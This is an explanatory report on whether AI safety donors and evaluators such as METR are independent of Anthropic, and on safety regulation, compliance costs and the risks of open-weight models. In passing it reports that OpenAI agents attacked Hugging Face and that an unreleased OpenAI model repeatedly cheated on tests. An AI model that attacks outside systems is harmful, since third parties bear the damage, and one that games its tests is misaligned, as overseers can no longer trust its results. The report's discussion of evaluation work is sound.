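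The Next Web argues that independent scrutiny of AI developers is coming to depend on those developers' share prices. The danger is not that donors will take money back. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports an argument that charities could keep donations from Anthropic staff even if the industry collapsed, unlike some grants from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. But a group that expects more money next year has a reason to hope that Anthropic prospers. (Transformer has an interest here too. It discloses in *Editorial standards and ethics* that most of its funding comes from Coefficient Giving, and says its funders don't choose or review its stories.)

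*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how donations from Anthropic's staff could influence research without anyone giving instructions. The staff share information, friends, financial advisers and an interest in the company's success. If enough of them favor the same kind of safety group, those groups will grow and others will shrink. The post acknowledges that the staff hold varied views and that some may fund campaigners who want AI development paused. Grant records will eventually show how the new money is divided. If groups that call for a halt to Anthropic's work get much less of it than groups that want to work with the company, critics will have decent evidence of dependence across the field, although donors might also prefer the cooperative groups because they think them more effective.

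### The Horizon fellowships

Safety donors first attracted wide suspicion in October 2023, when Politico reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places specialists in AI and biotechnology in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico said that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) called this covert influence by an organisation tied to OpenAI and Anthropic.

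The critics in Politico's reporting feared that the network's focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from more immediate rules restricting technology companies. If they were right, the result would have been weaker regulation, or corrosive capture, whereas Sacks complains of too much regulation.

Horizon's stated purpose was to supply people who understood the next technologies, after legislators had been slow to understand social media and the gig economy, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Scientific societies have also paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s. Fellows answer to the offices that take them on, and a senator can ignore their advice.

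Whoever pays for a fellowship influences which specialists Congress hears from. An office with a small budget may not look hard at the views of a fellow it doesn't have to pay. The Politico report establishes that Open Philanthropy had this opportunity, but not that fellows changed a bill. One could look for an effect by comparing the AI bills of offices that had fellows with those of similar offices that didn't. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) shows that the programme was openly recruiting in July 2026 and had more than 100 fellows and alumni, which should be enough for this comparison.

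### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The dispute over evaluators began with an essay that Amodei published on 12 September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer because companies were using AI to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He proposed that:

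1. every frontier developer should give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, continuing access like an employee's;
2. developers in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stood in the way;
3. democratic governments should try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

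Sacks objected to the second step in particular. In a reply that Townhall quotes, he accused the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also said METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, made a similar complaint on behalf of Chinese developers, accusing Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies".

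"Cartel" is a reasonable word for competitors who agree to limit what they produce. American antitrust law generally lets companies jointly ask the government for a rule that would restrict competition, but it doesn't let them agree on the restriction among themselves. Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging such an agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that co-ordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Altman's is the more damaging, but the consumers will have to prove that the companies actually agreed, and several executives praising the same essay doesn't amount to an agreement.

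It is also doubtful that a slowdown by the leaders alone would raise their profits. Suppose an open-weight developer is four months behind them, and the leaders go at half speed for a year. They would make six months' worth of progress while the open developer made twelve, which would put it two months ahead. In practice it would probably slow down a little too, since followers learn from the leaders' models. To profit, the cartel would have to restrain outsiders as well.

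Amodei did want to restrain outsiders. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes his view that regulating all American frontier companies, including unwilling ones, would be the most effective method. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* notes that in the essay he also asks for chip controls and a crackdown on distillation to widen the lead over China. Together, these measures would slow Meta if it reached the frontier and hold back the Chinese developers of the strongest open models, while Anthropic kept its position. This supports the cartel charge better than anything about METR's donors. But someone who feared both runaway AI and the Chinese government would ask for the same measures, so they don't reveal Amodei's intent.

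### METR's donors, friends and findings

METR tests what AI agents can do and whether their developers might lose control of them. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI, founded it in 2022 as part of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and it became a separate organisation in 2023. In TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she said she left OpenAI partly because she thought a neutral third party should do evaluations, and that she had been one of the company's most openly critical employees.

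The most widely read attack on METR was a post by the writer Kevin Bass, which drew nearly 5 million views, according to Protos. Bass (2026) claimed that Anthropic shares made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio, that Good Ventures overwhelmingly funded METR and the groups around it, and that METR was therefore "on Anthropic's payroll". Protos did not check the claim.

The payroll claim is wrong by the account of METR, which says it has taken no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Barnes has also written that METR had not accepted payment from AI companies for evaluations. Its funding comes mostly from donations, and Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that it raised $71 million in six months. The portfolio claim is also doubtful. If Good Ventures' $10.1 billion didn't yet include the Anthropic shares and its other assets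 have kept their value, the $7.7 billion of shares would be about 43 per cent of the total, which is a very large part of a foundation's wealth but less than half.

Some money from Anthropic investors does reach METR. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists a 2025 award of $548,000, including matching funds, from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This is less than 1 per cent of what METR raised in those six months of 2026. The evidence conflicts on whether METR also receives money from Moskovitz. Longterm Wiki says METR has received more than $10 million through Coefficient Giving, and The American Conservative also names Open Philanthropy as a METR funder. METR's own list of donors names neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, which combine money from many donors. METR could settle this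 by publishing amounts and, for pooled funds, the original sources.

METR depends on developers in other ways. They give it large amounts of free model use, and it can't examine an unreleased model unless they give it access. It also competes with them for staff, so a researcher may want a job at the company she is evaluating.

Critics also point to personal ties between METR and the developers. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. It quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile account, adds that Christiano once shared a house with Amodei. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would often require METR staff to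 step aside, because accountants who had lived with or dated the people they audit would generally count as conflicted. He is probably right, though accountants take fees from the companies they audit and METR does not.

Gyges's stronger complaint is that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time. The terms announced in October partly address this. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought much more control over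 what evaluators published.

Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. Other evaluators have weaker terms, and those on the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators are supposed to hold no shares in the developer and receive no funding from it. The American Conservative says Anthropic is paying Accenture, another of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. If that is correct, it is a much clearer conflict of interest than any donation to METR.

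METR's publications are better evidence of its independence than its donor list. Its best-known result, that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling about every seven months, is useful both to people who sell AI and to people who warn about it. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack, and that METR found an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on tests. Those findings embarrassed OpenAI, but an evaluator captured by Anthropic might also have published them, because OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor.

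A 2025 experiment suggests that METR is independent of Anthropic. METR had experienced programmers do real tasks on their own projects and randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. They mostly used Claude models, which Anthropic was then selling as a coding tool, and an evaluator under Anthropic's control would have been unlikely to publish such a result. Mowshowitz reports that in the autumn of 2026 METR also questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports, though it agreed that the risk was low. No case has yet become public in which METR thought that Anthropic should hold back a valuable model, which would be a harder test of its independence.

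### Erickson's column

Erick Erickson, a conservative commentator, made the whole funding argument in one Townhall column that September. The column is a useful example because Erickson makes many specific claims in it.

| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz led Anthropic's first funding round | Wrong: Anthropic's 2021 announcement names Tallinn as the leader and Moskovitz as a participant |
| Moskovitz has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy | Unsupported: Longterm Wiki's estimate up to 2024 is a third of that, and it includes technical research |
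| The people who own Anthropic fund the movement to regulate it | Exaggerated: Forbes's upper limit for the Moskovitz stake is 0.8 per cent |
| Amodei's essay leaves out product liability, which would cost Anthropic | One-sided: in 2024 Anthropic proposed that developers share liability for catastrophes |
| Meta's open models are the most exposed competitor | Doubtful: by that summer most of the strongest open models were Chinese |
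| Anthropic hired its own evaluator | Half right: Anthropic chose METR but doesn't pay it |

Erickson also suggests that somebody organised the publicity around Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives. His evidence is that the Wall Street Journal published the story 18 minutes before Coxon posted, that the first three accounts to spread the post belonged to people whose groups had received money through Tallinn's fund, and that Coxon had held a scholarship from Good Ventures. He adds that 76 per cent of a sample of accounts that reposted it were foreign.

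Even if all of this is accurate, it is weak evidence of a campaign by Anthropic. People who resign in protest often tell a newspaper first. Tallinn's fund supports many groups that worry about AI, and those groups are the most likely to share such a warning. The reposts by foreign accounts mean little without comparable figures for other popular messages. The details do suggest that Coxon planned his announcement and had sympathetic friends.

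Erickson discloses at the end of the column that he asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, to connect the facts, and that it wrote nearly all of the column. Claude's conclusion that this looked like a campaign for regulatory capture adds no evidence, since a language model asked for a connection between facts will usually produce one.

### Groups that want to stop the developers

Some AI safety groups want to shut down Anthropic's main business, and the company's investors would be unlikely to fund them if they were paying for a campaign to protect it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on AI risk since long before Anthropic existed, wants an international halt to the development of AI smarter than people. PauseAI has protested outside the offices of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful models. ControlAI, which won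 over more than a hundred British parliamentarians, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

According to Longterm Wiki, the institute has received more than $20 million of Moskovitz's money. Open Philanthropy made its main grants there before 2021, when Anthropic was founded. Those grants are good evidence that the donors' beliefs came before their shares, but they don't show how the shares affect the donors' giving now. Tallinn's record is more informative. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in March 2023, nearly two years after he invested in Anthropic, calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. Amodei writes in his September essay that slowing down made little sense at the time.

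Relations between Anthropic and its more worried critics are often bad. In another essay Amodei accused some of them of thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". Mowshowitz called this a false narrative and criticised him for committing Anthropic to the race towards far more powerful AI. Such quarrels would be unlikely if Anthropic controlled the safety movement, but the parts of it that rely on Anthropic's money or access may still not be independent.

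A halt could still help the companies it was meant to stop. If governments banned training stronger models now, Anthropic and OpenAI would keep the best ones and nobody could overtake them. Their investors would probably hate it, because a valuation of $965 billion depends on a great deal of growth. An open-weight developer that was about to catch up would also have reason to object, even if every campaigner for the halt were sincere and had never taken a donation from an Anthropic shareholder.

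## Whether safety rules keep competitors out

A rule can protect the leading companies even if everyone who campaigned for it was sincere. The usual reason is that some compliance costs, such as writing a safety plan, don't grow with a company's size, so a small developer has to recover them from fewer sales.

### A fixed cost and a revenue threshold

Suppose, for illustration, that complying with a safety law costs any developer $2 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $50 million would spend 4 per cent of it on compliance, and one with $10 billion would spend 0.02 per cent. If both would otherwise keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, compliance would reduce the small company's profit by 40 per cent and the large one's by 0.2 per cent.

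Now suppose the law applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million. The small company pays nothing, and a company just over the threshold bears the heaviest burden, 0.4 per cent of its revenue. That company is still at a disadvantage to the one with revenue of $10 billion, but a gap of less than half a percentage point is unlikely to decide which of them survives.

The example assumes that neither company has done any compliance work, but the leading developers already do much of what such laws require, so a newcomer may be the only one to pay the full $2 million. HKS Student Policy Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization Maybe Holding Start-Ups Back* describes a simulation in which compliance costs cut start-ups' operating margins significantly but not those of the technology giants. The simulation treats gross profit and expenses as fixed shares of revenue, so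 it does more to illustrate the arithmetic than to test whether it holds for real companies.

### What compliance is likely to cost

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs for large models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which the policy group published during the final negotiations over the Act to argue for stricter rules. It covers the European Parliament's draft, the most demanding version under discussion, rather than the law that eventually passed. The analysis draws on public data, interviews with experts at AI companies and evaluators, and costs in other regulated industries. It assumes that a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months, at San Francisco salaries, and would pay for a second outside evaluation after failing the first. It also includes €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

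| Training computation (FLOP) | Compliance cost per model | Investment per model | Compliance as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €0.8 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €1.0 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1.4 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

Compliance costs rise by about 70 per cent from the smallest models to the largest, while investment rises 33-fold, so the cost of compliance is close to fixed. The Future Society called it negligible for models of every size.

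That conclusion depends on what counts as investment. The estimate includes buying all the chips, which a developer could rent or reuse for its next model. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, put the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million in 2023. Compliance would cost about 1.4 per cent of that, treating euros and dollars as equal, which is 20 times the share in the table. If training costs rise in proportion to computation, a model with 10^25 operations would have cost about $10 million to train, and compliance would add nearly 10 per cent. These shares are probably too high, because training costs leave out much of a developer's spending on staff, but a developer that rents its chips would still notice the expense.

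The official American estimate is much lower. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, drafted a rule requiring developers of the largest models to report to it every quarter. The bureau expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) calculates that this is 333 hours per company, or about $33,500 at $100.61 an hour, the rate for lawyers in a California study he cites. Three trade groups said the bureau's figure was far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500. Even the top of that range is less than 0.2 per cent of $500 million.

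Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours, and concluded that officials systematically underestimate such costs. For this rule, however, the chatbots' estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours, and one was below the official figure. His better evidence is a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, which found that agencies' paperwork estimates were sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low.

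Businesses that build on open models also face compliance costs. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites a 2024 estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office that compliance for a high-risk system would cost about $600,000 at first and $100,000 a year afterwards. The Act's high-risk category includes software for choosing job applicants, so a start-up that built such software would face these costs whether it used an open model or a closed one.

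O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to make compliance cheaper by running tests, compiling reports and monitoring for incidents. They suggest laws that take effect only once AI can do most of this work at low cost, which would reduce the advantage of large firms. This may appeal to both sides, since O'Keefe co-wrote the 2023 paper proposing frontier regulation and Frazier generally prefers lighter rules. But the public would have less protection until the laws took effect, and automation can't help a developer meet a requirement that nobody can meet.

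### Duties that nobody can perform after publication

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists safeguards that society might want from frontier developers. A company that publishes its weights can check its training data, tell the public about risks and let the government test a model before release. But Ball acknowledges in a footnote that monitoring how people use its models is "often, though not always" infeasible for such a company. He adds that the company cannot guarantee some of the other safeguards, because users can remove them, and he calls the solution "unclear".

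Neither Meta with $10 billion nor a university with $10,000 could monitor or recall the copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines, so it makes no sense to express the cost of these duties as a percentage of revenue.

Liability for modified copies is different, because a developer can at least pay damages. Suppose a company with revenue of $10 billion expects to gain $3 million from publishing a model's weights, through goodwill and improvements by outsiders. Compliance costs $2 million, leaving a gain of $1 million. If publication also brings a 1 per cent chance of a $200 million judgment, that adds an expected cost of $2 million, and the company does better to keep the weights private. The two costs together are only 0.04 per cent of its revenue, but whether they deter publication depends on how they compare with the gain from publishing, which may be very small.

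Some duties are lighter for developers of open-weight models. The EU code of practice requires developers to report serious incidents within two to ten days of becoming aware of them, depending on the incident. A company that cannot see how people use its model will learn of fewer incidents, so it will have fewer to report.

Careful wording can avoid imposing an impossible duty. California's legislators, for example, limited SB 1047's shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. The European draft whose compliance costs The Future Society estimated did impose such a duty, because it covered models under open-source licences and required developers to design them for appropriate safety "throughout" their life cycle. The Future Society presented its figures as an upper bound, but they are not one for an open developer because they leave out the cost of keeping a model safe after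 other people have altered it.

### Compute, revenue and capability tests

Whether a developer has such duties depends first on a law's test for whom it covers. The table draws on O'Keefe and Frazier for the federal draft and SB 1047, on Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) for SB 53, and on Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) for New York's first version.

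| Law or proposal | Test | Consequence for open developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | High-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | No exemption for a small company or an open licence |
| Federal reporting rule, 2024 draft | More than 10^26 operations | Covers a large model whatever its developer earns |
| SB 1047, vetoed | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Exempts cheaper models even if they become very capable |
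| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | A low-revenue developer has only the lighter duties |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | A frontier model and more than $100 million spent on training such models | Exempts most small laboratories |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's example | More than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Exempts all but the largest spenders |

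An advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can usually tell before training whether a model will exceed it. But computation gets cheaper each year, so Ball expects a fixed threshold to start covering smaller firms that may be unable to comply. SB 1047 also included a cost condition meant to prevent this.

A revenue test suits a small company that gives its models away, since it may earn little however good the models are. It offers no relief to Meta, whose advertising revenue counts even if its open models earn nothing. Skadden notes that SB 53 also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a small laboratory inside a large group gets no relief either. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law. (Its statement that the compute threshold is several orders of magnitude above existing models is wrong. Meta's largest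 model of 2024 was already within a factor of three.)

A revenue test can miss dangerous models whose developers earn little revenue. A capability test would cover those models, but it can quickly become a burden on small firms. Ball estimates that a given capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million to produce today would cost $1 million in two years, and a law that applied to every model with that capability would by then cover many small laboratories.

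The first version of New York's rules covered only large developers, defined as companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. It counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the computation cost more than $5 million, but a small open developer that spent $6 million on a single distilled model still would not have been covered.

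A small developer also needs to know who can change the test. California's officials can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, while New York's regulators can make rules themselves, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that an amendment signed in March 2026 otherwise brought New York's law close to California's. Penalties are also similar in scale, capped at $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. California's cap is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company subject to the heavier duties, so a fine of that size is unlikely to threaten the company's survival.

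### The case for regulating companies by size

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover all the activities of companies that spend heavily on AI. Part of their argument is that nobody has settled how much computation counts as training when a developer uses one model to write training material for another, restarts a failed run or lets a model keep learning after release. Two states could count it differently, and a developer could arrange its accounting to stay just below a computation threshold.

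They also argue that capability tests give a developer a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one could bring the developer under regulation. Such abilities may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A spending test avoids both problems, because legislators can apply it before anyone agrees on which abilities are dangerous.

Some risks don't come from a single model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, an employee might sabotage a company's security, or many small models might together do what one large model could. A law that regulates companies can address all of these. It can also require reports at regular intervals, which avoids arguments over whether an updated model counts as new. A high threshold would let a short-staffed regulator focus on a few firms.

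A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that such a trick would be obvious.

If models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, a law that covers only the largest spenders would miss many of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this problem. They mention strict limits on using and possessing powerful models, but think these would endanger personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They are more confident about investing in the defence of critical infrastructure.

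This objection is especially serious for open weights. The sample law would not cover a company that spends $200 million a year and publishes a model somewhat behind the frontier, or anyone who downloaded that model. This exemption is good for competition, but it is acceptable for safety only if the marginal risk is small.

Their comparison with other industries also fits closed models better than open ones. They liken AI developers to banks, whose mistakes can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast them with drug makers, whose later conduct usually can't make a drug more dangerous once it has shipped. A published model is more like the drug, because its developer's later conduct makes little difference to existing copies. The most useful time to examine it is therefore before release, so a regulator might need product tests for open models even if it supervised the largest companies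 as a whole.

### What Europe's data protection law did to markets

The AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects on competition, but economists have studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It came into force on 25 May 2018 and applies to companies anywhere that handle EU residents' personal data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is larger.

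In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the outside suppliers that websites use to place advertisements, host videos or count visitors. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular sites during 2018, through a connection that appeared to come from France, and used software to record which suppliers each site contacted.

One week after the law took effect, links between sites and suppliers had fallen by 15 per cent, and concentration among suppliers had risen by 17 per cent. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook. Among advertising suppliers, links fell by 24 per cent and concentration rose by about 25 per cent. By the end of the year the overall figures had returned to their earlier levels, though advertising was still about 6 per cent more concentrated.

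Johnson and colleagues trust the short-run results more, because sites had been adding suppliers for years and there was no clean comparison group. They also had no data on prices. Regulators imposed no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so the recovery may have come from sites no longer worrying about enforcement rather than from small suppliers learning to comply. The rise in concentration is evidence that a law can help large firms, but it doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for showing capture.

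The effect on mobile apps was larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2 percent. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

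*GDPR and the lost generation of innovative apps*, a later abstract from the University of Cambridge, reports that the apps that left had very few users, so most of the departures probably did little harm. The loss of new apps mattered more. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 per cent. Developers can't tell in advance which apps people will like, so when fewer developers try, some of the apps that never get made would have been popular.

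Janßen and colleagues used an economic model to estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32 per cent of the benefit they got from apps. This figure depends on the model's assumptions and doesn't count the value of better privacy. The law reached developers worldwide, so the researchers also struggled to find unaffected apps for comparison. Another change in the Play Store at the same time could therefore explain part of the decline.

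### How far the comparison carries over

An app can cost very little to make, so legal advice and a data protection officer may be a large part of the budget. Training a frontier model is so expensive that most potential competitors never start. A company that can raise $100 million for a training run can probably raise another $2 million for compliance. The GDPR studies are therefore poor evidence that disclosure rules would stop many developers from building frontier models, particularly if the rules exempt companies with low revenue.

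The comparison is closer for people who adapt open models. The Google engineer who wrote the "no moat" memo estimated that some adaptations cost about $100. If every adapted model needed a $50,000 assessment, most hobbyists and many small firms would give up. As with apps, nobody would know which useful models had been lost. SB 1047's $10 million threshold for fine-tuning would have exempted these people from most of its duties.

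Customers could also favour large developers on their own initiative, as websites did. A hospital worried about its own legal duties may want a supplier with complete records and staff to answer questions. A cautious business may choose a closed model because it comes with the technical documents that the EU lets many open developers skip. An exemption based on revenue wouldn't prevent this, because a small developer would lose the sale even though it is exempt.

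## How much risk open weights add

A rule that makes hobbyists give up, or steers hospitals towards large suppliers, does some harm. That harm may be worth accepting if open release adds a serious danger that the rule would reduce, and the rule can then serve the public even though closed developers profit from it. If open release adds little danger, or the rule wouldn't reduce it, their profit is much harder to excuse. So anyone trying to meet Carpenter and Moss's first requirement, a defensible account of the public interest, needs to estimate the marginal risk of open release.

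### The marginal-risk framework

Early warnings about open weights often relied on showing that a model could do something harmful, such as give accurate information about a dangerous virus. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) objects that the same information may already be on the internet, and argues for counting only the risk that open models add.

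Suppose a criminal group has a 2 per cent chance of carrying out an attack with ordinary tools (the figures here are invented). Its chance rises to 3 per cent if it can sometimes trick a closed model into helping, and to 3.5 per cent if it also has an open one. The marginal risk of open release is the difference between the last two figures, half a percentage point.

Kapoor and colleagues divide the analysis into six steps:

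1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Establish how society already defends itself, for example with spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those tools and defences.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defences, perhaps with the help of open models.
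6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven published studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. Those six weren't necessarily wrong, but on their own they could not show that open models had increased the danger.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method to two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models made these much easier to produce and had already caused documented harm. So the method doesn't always favour open release, although several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

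Both verdicts are about the models of early 2024. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework cannot account for unforeseen dangers or show whether a release's benefits outweigh its risks.

NTIA adopted a similar approach that year. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- the risk is greater when the weights are public than when they are private;
- it is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, or from less powerful AI;
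- it comes from future releases and exceeds the risk from weights that are already public.

The third condition makes sense because a restriction can't recall old models. But it can mislead if officials apply it to one release at a time. If each new model raises the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, twenty releases add 2 points, even though no single one looks alarming. NTIA partly anticipated this, warning that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

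NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* also warns that evidence for a restriction may arrive too late to be useful, because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. It prefers monitoring, and suggests watching the best closed models for early warning, since open ones will probably match them within months or years.

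### How far open models trail

How much warning this gives depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the leading closed ones. Most people who gave NTIA an estimate in 2024 put the lag between six months and a year and a half. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on biological safeguards, cites a May 2026 Epoch AI analysis whose title gives a lag of four months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares the hacking ability of open and closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed ones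 by 6 to 10 months.

Open models were also cheaper to run. A long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

The number of months by which open models trail closed ones is an imperfect measure of danger, because closed models don't improve at a steady rate. UK AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen in April 2026, when it tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The open model GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those jumps. An open model can therefore be a few months behind and still lack the most worrying abilities, but defenders may have only those few months before it gains them.

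### The test of Kimi K3

While American officials argued over whether to restrict Kimi K3, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot published the weights.

One test used 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. A model earned credit for each stage it reached in turning a flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best closed models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

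The other test was the simulated network attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The network was an easy target because it had a route deliberately built into it and nobody was defending it.

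These results show that K3 added to what open models could already do, which is the comparison NTIA's third condition requires. They are less informative about how K3 compares with closed models. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers can't do that. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses, so K3's weaker scores don't prove that its marginal risk is low.

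Better safeguards on K3 would have given only limited protection, because users can remove them from published weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may also be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

### Evidence on biological weapons

The evidence on biology is harder to interpret, partly because nobody can safely test the whole threat. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 which found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in getting the information needed for an attack. Models have improved much since then. In April 2026 the biosecurity group SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological filters off. The models beat every human expert's score on tests of knowledge, but the results on practical, multi-step tasks were less conclusive.

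A model that answers questions correctly may not help people succeed in a laboratory. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three ways to test for misuse: automated questions, probing by experts, and "uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people do a task. Uplift trials come closest to measuring marginal risk. A randomised trial published in February 2026 found that novices with AI models were not significantly more likely to complete a series of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. But it used models from mid-2025, and it didn't test trained biologists, who might benefit more.

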